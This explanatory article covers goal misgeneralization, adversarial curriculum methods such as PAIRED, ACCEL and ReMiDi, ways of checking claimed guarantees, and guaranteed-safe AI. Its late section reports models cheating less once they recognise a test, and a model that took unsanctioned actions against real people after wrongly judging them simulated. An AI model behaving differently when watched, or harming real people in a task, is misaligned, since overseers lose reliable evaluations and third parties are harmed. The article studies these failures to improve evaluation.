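When the cheese is in cell 3, it blocks the way to the corner, so no strategy satisfies both goals and a search for one fails. The goals don't really conflict, though, because the mouse cannot reach the corner whatever it does, so it may as well eat the cheese. Minimising the largest regret over both goals gives this result, because failing to reach an unreachable corner causes no regret.

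Ordinary training would not favour the strategy "corner first, then cheese" over going to the corner and staying there. The corner and the cheese were both in cell 1 during training, so the two strategies earned the same reward. To get the first strategy, the designer has to list the candidate goals and ask for a strategy that satisfies them all.

Some candidate goals conflict, so no single strategy can satisfy them all. For example, one goal might be to label code as an engineer would, and another to label it accurately. If the code has a fault that the engineer would miss, the first goal requires the label "correct" and the second requires "incorrect".

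The list of candidate goals is also hard to draw up. If it leaves out the intended goal, a strategy that satisfies every goal on the list may still fail the intended one. If it includes every goal that fits the training data, then every action in a new situation is forbidden by some goal on the list, and no strategy can satisfy them all. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar approach, in which an agent keeps all the rules that fit its training and defers to humans where they disagree. They warn that this may be too conservative if the rules must all agree, and that averaging over the rules makes the result depend heavily on the prior.

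## Training against the environments where the agent does worst

Exact methods can find a strategy with small worst-case regret only when the problem is small enough to write down. A robot with a camera faces far too many possible states for that. Reinforcement learning can aim for the same guarantee by having a second program, the *adversary*, choose the training levels. The adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, the agent trains on them, and the two steps repeat.

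The usual alternative, *domain randomisation*, draws levels from a fixed distribution throughout training, so rare levels stay rare even if the agent fails in them every time.

### A second agent as a yardstick

Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best strategy for a level, but that strategy is usually unknown in a complex game. Dennis and colleagues therefore train a second agent, the *antagonist*, on the same levels. Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret as the antagonist's best result in a level minus the main agent's average result. The adversary builds each maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the main agent learns to reduce it.

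The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail there. It does best with mazes that only the antagonist solves, and its reward is higher when those mazes are easier. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 for solving one maze in 10 steps and 0.5 for solving another in 50. If the main agent fails in both, the adversary gets 0.9 for the first maze and 0.5 for the second. The mazes therefore start easy and get harder as the main agent learns.

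An adversary that minimises the agent's reward can wall off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. On a hand-made labyrinth that none of the agents had seen in training, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained by domain randomisation.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent minimises its largest regret if training reaches a point where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy (a Nash equilibrium) and the adversary and the antagonist cannot do better by changing theirs together. They do not prove that training reaches such a point.

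### Replaying and editing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether this kind of training prevents goal misgeneralization in practice. They used two later adversaries, which keep a buffer of 4,096 levels instead of learning to build levels from scratch.

The first adversary, a version of *prioritized level replay* (PLR), alternates between searching for levels and training the agent. To search, it draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer. It trains the agent only on levels from this buffer.

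The second, ACCEL, also edits levels. After the agent has trained on a level, ACCEL makes 12 small random changes to it, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high. One useful level can therefore produce many similar ones, whereas PLR can only get another by sampling from the training distribution.

Both adversaries need to estimate regret, and the researchers compared two ways of doing so. One subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has achieved there. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) recommends this kind of estimate because the best past return doesn't depend on the agent's current strategy. But the estimate is too low until the agent has done well in the level at least once. For example, if the agent's best and average returns are both 0.2 in a level where 0.9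 is possible, the estimate is 0 but the true regret is 0.7.

The other estimate uses the exact optimum. In a cheese maze, a program finds the shortest path to the cheese, and a path of 21 steps is worth 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. Computing the optimum is practical only in small worlds, but it shows how well the adversaries would work if the estimate were not a problem.

### Three grid worlds

Each experiment took place on a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent saw the whole grid.

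- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is normally in the top left corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese normally lies on a dish. Reaching either object ends the run, but only the cheese earns a reward. The agent's input shows the dish six times and the cheese once, which makes the dish easier to learn.
- *Keys and Chests* is a grid version of the game by Langosco and colleagues, normally with three keys and ten chests.

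In the distinguishing levels, where the proxy goal and the true goal can require different actions, the cheese is somewhere else on the grid, or there are ten keys and only three chests. These levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training in the cheese worlds lasted 200 million steps, enough for about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 0.001%, domain randomisation therefore presented only about 16 distinguishing levels. The researchers then tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

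Domain randomisation failed in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The agents that failed had the skill but pursued the wrong goal, since they did well in ordinary levels and collected plenty of proxy reward in the distinguishing ones.

The regret-based methods mostly still generalised correctly at lower shares of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did so at 1%, and some did so below that. ACCEL with the exact optimum did well in all three worlds at every share above 0. This worked because the adversaries chose distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the training distribution.

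The researchers trained every method for the same number of steps, but not for the same computing time. Training with an adversary took about twice as long in the cheese worlds, 80 minutes instead of 40, because estimating regret requires extra runs. When the researchers trained for longer in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1%, though it improved little at lower shares. Some of the adversaries' advantage in that world may therefore come from extra computation.

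The researchers also tried adversaries that choose levels with low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes in these adversaries' buffer, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents then failed even in ordinary levels.

### Where the adversaries failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used the best return so far to estimate regret. In a level with only three chests, the mouse rarely opens all of them by chance. If it has never opened more than one and still opens one on average, the estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. Lucky runs are more common in levels with ten chests, so those levels get higher estimates. ACCEL then fills its buffer with edited copies of the wrong levels, which may be why it did even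 worse than PLR.

When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, both adversaries failed in all three worlds. PLR can only replay levels it has already sampled, and the edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese to a random position, or swap which of the two objects was scarce. This version found distinguishing levels even at a share of 0, with either regret estimate. A more restricted version placed the cheese outside the corner only as often as the training distribution did. It did worse than the original ACCEL, because at a share of 0.1%, 999 out of 1,000 edited copies of a useful level would have the cheese back in the corner.

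A designer who allows the unrestricted edits still has to think of the cheese's position as something that can vary.

### Levels the agent cannot tell apart

The agents in these experiments saw the whole level, so one strategy could be optimal in every level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen when some levels look the same to the agent.

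In their example, the adversary can choose ordinary mazes or two T-shaped ones. The T-mazes are identical except that the goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent cannot see which maze it is in. Going to the goal earns 1 and going to the other end earns −1. As in the two-doors problem without the knock, the best the agent can do is toss a coin, which gives a regret of 1 in both T-mazes.

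In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9. Even an agent that fails in every ordinary maze has more regret in the T-mazes. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, each half the time, although the agent has nothing left to learn there, and the agent never practises on the ordinary mazes, where it could improve.

Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. No strategy has a largest regret below 1, so the agent meets the criterion whether it solves every ordinary maze or none of them.

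Regret that no strategy can remove is called *irreducible*. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that there is no irreducible regret after a given history exactly when a single action is optimal in every state the agent might be in. If the possible states require conflicting actions, a more accurate representation of the history does not remove the regret, because the history does not contain enough information to determine which state the agent is in.

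### Settling one group of levels at a time

Beukman and colleagues solve a series of games instead of one:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game, and note which levels the adversary uses there.
2. List every history that can occur when the agent follows its strategy in those levels, and fix its behaviour after these histories.
3. Remove those levels. The adversary now picks the level with the highest regret among the rest, and the agent may change its behaviour only after histories that are not on the list.
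4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first game fixes the agent's behaviour in the T-mazes, where it will always toss a coin. An ordinary maze looks different from the start, so the agent can still learn the best route there and reduce its regret to 0.

Suppose a third T-maze looks like the other two, has its goal on the left, and gives a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. The agent has to toss its coin there too, so its regret is 0.5. It could reduce this to 0 by always going left, but its regret in the T-maze with the goal on the right would then rise to 2.

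Beukman and colleagues prove that each new game leaves the agent's regret unchanged in the settled levels and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels. The final strategy therefore still has the smallest possible worst-case regret across all levels.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure. It trains for a fixed number of steps in each game and stops after a few games, such as four. It uses a single neural network, which it updates only on histories that the settled levels cannot produce. These updates can still alter the network's behaviour after old histories, so the algorithm preserves earlier results only approximately.

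In a comparison that gave both ReMiDi and PLR exact regret values, PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes when the adversary could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes. Its agents did worse than ReMiDi's on a set of standard test mazes. The result was similar when the adversary could blindfold the agent. PLR kept the agent blindfolded nearly all the time, though the agent still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

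In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The adversary chose whether to show the agent the answer, and the reward was multiplied by ten when the answer was hidden. An agent that has to guess earns about −9.7 on average out of a possible 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret is at most 2, even for an agent that always pulls the wrong lever. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on rounds with hidden answers, and its agent failed when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent guessed as well as PLR's when the answer was hidden and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

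The last experiment used simulated robots that had to walk forward. The adversary could disturb their movements, or replace the task with one where the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average reward for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | PLR | Reward-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
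| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to ordinary regret estimates being too inaccurate to make the adversary settle on levels with irreducible regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires computing which histories the settled levels can produce, which is easy in a small maze but may be impractical elsewhere.

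### Better estimates of regret

*No Regrets* (2024) tested common regret estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. The paper defines a level's *learnability*, or how much an agent can still learn from it, as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and is 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An estimate based on the best return so far showed no correlation with learnability.

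Learnability may speed up training, but it can miss levels that expose a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there never eats cheese that lies elsewhere, so p is 0 and the level gets the same score as an impossible one, even though the mouse's true regret there is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability as a protection against goal misgeneralization.

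*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the agent's own predictions of reward. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.3 at the start of a maze, expects 0.8 after picking up a key, and then wanders off and fails. If its predictions are right and the maze involves no chance, a reward of about 0.8 was possible, so its regret at the start was at least 0.5. The estimate can work even when the agent does badly in that run. However, predictions can be too optimistic in impossible levels, so the method scores any level the agent has never solved as 0. This means it would also miss a mouse that never eats the cheese.

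They tested this estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to open a locked door, though it can solve most random mazes without one. The new estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL on 13 × 13 grids. On 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 grids, both did much worse than a trained generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. This generator learns more directly which parts of the maze were difficult for the agent, but training with it takes about four times as long.

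*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds to the regret estimate a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in the level. It also favours levels where training seems to make other levels easier for the agent. After 10,000 updates, or about 14 hours, its agents solved unfamiliar mazes at least as well as ACCEL's did after 20,000 updates and 27 hours.

### Does the training converge?

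Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the first proof that a method of this kind converges. Their adversary assigns a probability to each level on a fixed, finite list instead of building levels, and gets a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. The bonus gives it a single best response to each of the agent's strategies, which the proof requires. The adversary also has to learn much faster than the agent.

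The proof shows that, at some point in training, the agent has a strategy that small changes can hardly improve against the adversary's best response. It does not show that training ends with this strategy or that its regret is low. A mouse that always goes to the corner might be in this position if every slightly different strategy also misses the cheese. The theorem on goal misgeneralization requires the strategy's largest regret to be close to the smallest possible, which the convergence proof does not guarantee. The bound on training time grows as 1/ε⁴ for a small tolerance ε, so a tolerance ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many steps.

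Monette and colleagues dropped several of their assumptions in the experiments because the agents performed better without them. For example, they usually replaced low-scoring levels on the list with new ones. In a maze benchmark where they could compute exact regret, their agents clearly beat all the others on the hardest solvable levels. In two benchmarks more complex than the maze, they got their best results with learnability, which the proof does not cover.

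### Other players and language models

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends the method to games with several players. Its adversary picks both the level and the opponent or partner, because an agent may do well in a level against one opponent and badly against another.

Researchers training language models have mostly borrowed the idea of adapting the training tasks, but not the regret criterion. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several systems that match the difficulty of a simulated environment to the model's ability. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model being trained examines its own failures and changes the settings of the program that generates its next tasks. According to that paper, most earlier methods choose tasks by rules of thumb or on a fixed schedule.

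*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) objects that language models used as teachers rely on prompting instead of pursuing a defined objective, and usually cannot observe the learner as it trains. A language model may well propose a situation that random edits would never produce, such as the pandemic in the restaurant-booking example. But the regret theorems apply to an agent trained this way only if the tasks it receives come close to maximising its regret.

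### What synthesis provides and training does not

A synthesised strategy comes with a proof that covers every environment in the set, whereas a trained strategy comes with test results. If the worst environment the adversary finds has a regret of 0.05, the largest regret over the whole set is at least 0.05, but it could be 0.8 in an environment the adversary never tried. A guarantee needs an upper limit, which the verified loops for hidden-state problems get by computing the strategy's exact result in the worst environment of the set.

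Abdel Sadek and colleagues found such untried or unlearned cases when they tested their own agents. They placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze, leaving the walls and the mouse's starting position unchanged. Agents trained with the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed at certain positions.

Training also cannot show that a goal is impossible. If regret stays high, the agent may need more practice, the estimate may be wrong, or no strategy may do better. In the T-mazes, an agent stuck at a regret of 1 might seem to have failed to learn, whereas an exact algorithm would prove that 1 is the minimum.

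## Checking a claimed guarantee

A person who receives a strategy with a claimed guarantee can check the strategy in each listed environment separately, which is usually much easier than repeating the search that produced it. They can then ask whether the list covers the world in which the strategy will run.

### Recheck each environment separately

A fixed finite-state strategy and one environment together form a *Markov chain*, a model with chance but no decisions. Each state of the chain pairs an environment state with a memory state. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* relies on this construction. No algorithm can find the best strategy for every POMDP, but the expected reward of a given finite-state strategy can be computed by solving a system of equations.

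Suppose a robot has to get through a gate but cannot see whether its lock is open or closed. Turning the key opens a closed lock with probability p and leaves an open one open. Pushing gets the robot through if the lock is open. If the lock is closed, pushing permanently jams the gate with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The lock starts closed. The strategy alternates between turning the key and pushing, so it needs two memory states.

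Let x be the probability of success when the lock is closed and the robot is about to turn the key, and y the probability when the lock is closed and the robot is about to push. Then

x = p + (1 − p) × y and y = 0.9 × x,

so x = p / (0.1 + 0.9p). If p is 0.5 in one environment and 0.2 in another, the robot succeeds with probability 0.91 in the first and 0.71 in the second. A claim of "at least 0.9 in both" is therefore false, and the check also identifies the environment where it fails.

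Finding a better strategy takes more work than checking one. This problem has 16 deterministic strategies with two memory states and about ten trillion with ten memory states. Checking any one of the ten-state strategies requires solving at most 20 equations, one for each combination of lock state and memory state.

For a deterministic environment, the checker can run the strategy until a combination of environment state, memory state and goal-tracker state repeats. The first railway grid has 16 states, the strategy needs at most 51 memory states and the tracker has three, so some combination must repeat within 2,448 steps. If the loop between the two visits contains no accepting state of the tracker, the claim is false.

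The checker needs a separate result for every environment. In the windy grid from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, one strategy has a reward of −970 in its worst environment, but −1 and 0 in the other two. Someone who tested it only in those two would have found nothing wrong.

If the strategy is a neural network, the checker usually has to rely on simulated runs. About 300 runs in one environment without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 1%, but they provide no evidence about any other environment.

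### Histories that no listed environment produces

The next question is which environments the designer left out, and a run of the strategy can sometimes reveal one. In the example with two railway grids and a Wumpus world, the agent starts at A and goes east, and in every listed environment it next observes "nil" or "danger". If its wheels slip and leave it at A, it observes "posA" instead. Its knowledge set is then empty, and the proof gives no basis for choosing an action.

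A designer can fill such gaps with arbitrary actions without affecting the guarantee, but this loses useful information. De Giacomo and colleagues also consider strategies that are undefined for some inputs, and the protocol they derive from such a strategy permits no action for those inputs. A program can treat such an input as a warning and hand control to an operator or a fallback routine. Just stopping may be dangerous, for example if the car is on the railway track.

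The alarm cannot sound in a listed environment, so if it sounds, the list is incomplete or a component has failed. Silence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In the first railway grid, for example, suppose B were in cell 22 instead of cell 24. The agent cannot detect B, so it would make the same observations and follow the same cycle through cells 11, 12, 13, 14 and 24. It would never visit B, and the alarm would never sound.

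This kind of permanent, silent failure is possible only if the goal depends on something the agent doesn't observe. If the alarm never sounds in a deterministic environment, the agent's whole sequence of observations matches the one it would get in some listed environment. The strategy achieves the goal in that listed environment, so if the goal depends only on those observations, the strategy achieves it in the actual environment too.

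An alarm may also come too late. Suppose that in both listed rooms a hollow sound means the door is safe, but in an unlisted third room a door that sounds hollow opens onto a pit. The agent knocks, hears a hollow sound and walks through, and it observes nothing unexpected until it falls.

When observations are random, every observation may be possible in every listed environment, so the designer needs a statistical test to detect an unlisted one. Suppose a knock on the left door sounds hollow with probability 0.8 in one listed room and 0.2 in the other, but the actual room is unlisted and the probability there is 0.5. After 52 hollow sounds and 48 dull ones, an agent that started with even odds gives the first room odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Yet in either listed room, the probability of a count this close to even is less than one in a million. Bayes' rule compares the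 listed rooms only with each other, so the designer has to check separately whether any of them fits the data.

### Guarantees that don't need an exact list

More data may not correct an agent's beliefs if its list of possible environments omits the true one. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 15 flips, the agent predicts tails with probability 11/17, or about 0.65, but the next 16 flips are all heads. The agent makes the same mistake with each new block, and each block is twice as long as the last.

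The essay argues that an agent in the real world can never list its true environment exactly, because the world is too complex and contains the agent itself, so the agent would need a complete model of its own workings.

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision-making for this situation. Alexander Appel, under the name Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy first set it out in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In its simplest form, a hypothesis assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of just one. This set, called a *credal set*, is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward over the set and chooses the action with the highest value.

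*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the rule with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An opponent called Omega picks one of them, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. An agent that thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to its bet expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the answers and the agent's bets, and picks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents on average.

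An infra-Bayesian agent can use a credal set that allows for every way of choosing the question. Betting then has a negative worst-case value and refusing has a value of 0, so the agent refuses without needing a model of Omega. But it also refuses when someone picks the question by tossing a coin, and gives up a gain of 5 cents each time.

The agent can learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose a delivery robot chooses each day between a canal path, which works half the time, and a street, where success depends on how people behave. The street's success probability is between 0.6 and 0.9 under hypothesis A, and between 0.3 and 0.9 under hypothesis B. The best guaranteed value is 0.6 under A (taking the street) and 0.5 under B (taking the canal path). An adversary may choose a new probability within the true range each day, based on everything the robot has done so far.

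The robot can take the street until its success rate there falls clearly below 0.6, then switch permanently to the canal path. If the adversary keeps the street at 0.6 or better, the robot gets at least the value A guarantees. If the adversary makes the street worse for long enough to matter, the results rule out A, and the robot only has to match the 0.5 B guarantees.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves upper bounds on regret for problems of this kind. Regret here means T times the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis, minus the expected total reward over T rounds. The guaranteed value is a lower standard than the best result possible in the actual environment, so if the street happens to work 80% of the time, the robot still only has to approach 0.6.

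Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to tasks with several steps. In one of their theorems, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. An adversary chooses the transition probabilities and rewards from sets that the agent does not know in advance. With suitably scaled rewards, some algorithm has a regret that grows no faster than

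H × √(S³ × A × T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero, and a hundred times as many episodes make the bound on it about ten times smaller. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3.

The theorem can still require many episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the formula gives an average shortfall of about 632/√T after T episodes, so reaching 0.01 takes around four billion episodes, even ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The number actually needed may be much lower, because Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match. Their algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

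*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one class of problems, in which the actions and outcomes each form a ball and linear equations link them. The algorithm keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each action. It picks the action with the best worst-case reward under that guess, repeats it many times and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the guess, the algorithm enlarges the guess to include it. Otherwise, the reward was close to what the guess predicted.

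The algorithm needs to enlarge the guess only about log T times, so damaging surprises are rare. With blocks of fixed length, regret grows as T to the power 2/3. An improved version, which the researchers found with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra, ends a block as soon as the evidence against the guess is strong enough, which reduces regret to about √T. But small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make it NP-hard.

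Software for such agents is at an early stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a first proof of concept, for decision problems in which the state does not change. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities.

To check a guarantee of this kind, a reader needs to know which hypothesis is supposed to be true and what reward that hypothesis guarantees. The actual environment must satisfy at least one of the hypotheses, but it doesn't have to be on a list of candidate environments. A hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true but guarantees nothing useful. As with most regret bounds, the agent must also be able to recover from its early mistakes.

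### Whether a test looks like deployment

For most trained agents, the evidence for a claimed guarantee is a set of test results. The test and the real task are different environments, so the results are sure to carry over only if the agent cannot tell them apart.

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it notices a sign that it is in a test, but misbehaves in 30% of its other runs. If 99% of the test runs contain such a sign and real tasks never do, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.3%, and 100 tests have a 74% chance of finding none. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.3% more precisely.

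Recent models often treat a situation as a possible test. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in nearly all cases of one alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's stricter measure, which counts only cases where the model's internal state links awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

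A tester can measure how much a sign of testing affects a model's behaviour by changing only that sign. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. If it holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

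Test results can also hold outside the test if the agent recognises the test but behaves the same way regardless. Cheema calls this *evaluation invariance*. An experiment like peralice's can disprove it, but can support it only for the signs of being tested that the tester thought to vary.

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part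 of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to treat nothing in it as real. This makes sense because an agent's behaviour depends on what it observes and infers, and it may draw the same inference in deployment. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the agent recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in this investigation. Either better training or awareness of the test could explain the lower rate of bad behaviour.

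### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want to certify AI systems by proof instead of relying on tests. In a talk in 2023, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed how to obtain quantitative safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

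- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the terms of synthesis, these are the environment set, the goal and the recheck of a fixed strategy.

Since then, researchers have developed theory for world models that don't assign exact probabilities, including Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds and Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple set up a programme to develop the scheme, helped to fund both. These results cover small formal problems and are still far from certifying a general-purpose AI agent. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents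 will always behave as intended.

The main objection is that the world model may be incomplete. Even a flawless proof does not protect anyone from a danger the model leaves out, such as the room where a hollow door opens onto a pit. A better verifier does not help, because it checks the system only against the model. Appel and Kosoy themselves point out that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states.

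Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact if it allows for everything that actually happens. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, while a set of distributions covers the people around it. Such a model may be much easier to write or learn than a complete one, and a proof based on it holds for every behaviour the set allows. An alarm for observations the model rules out can catch some of the remaining errors.

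A guarantee that assumes only limits on what the environment can do works best for narrow tasks. Suppose a slow delivery robot needs half a second to stop and must be standing still before anyone reaches it. If the model assumes only that people move no faster than 10 metres per second, the robot has to start braking whenever someone comes within about 5 metres. The proof doesn't depend on why people move as they do. Covering vehicles at up to 30 metres per second as well would increase the distance to about 15 metres, and on a busy street the robot might never move. For an AI agent that writes software and talks to people, it is much harder to find limits that are true and still let the agent do something useful.
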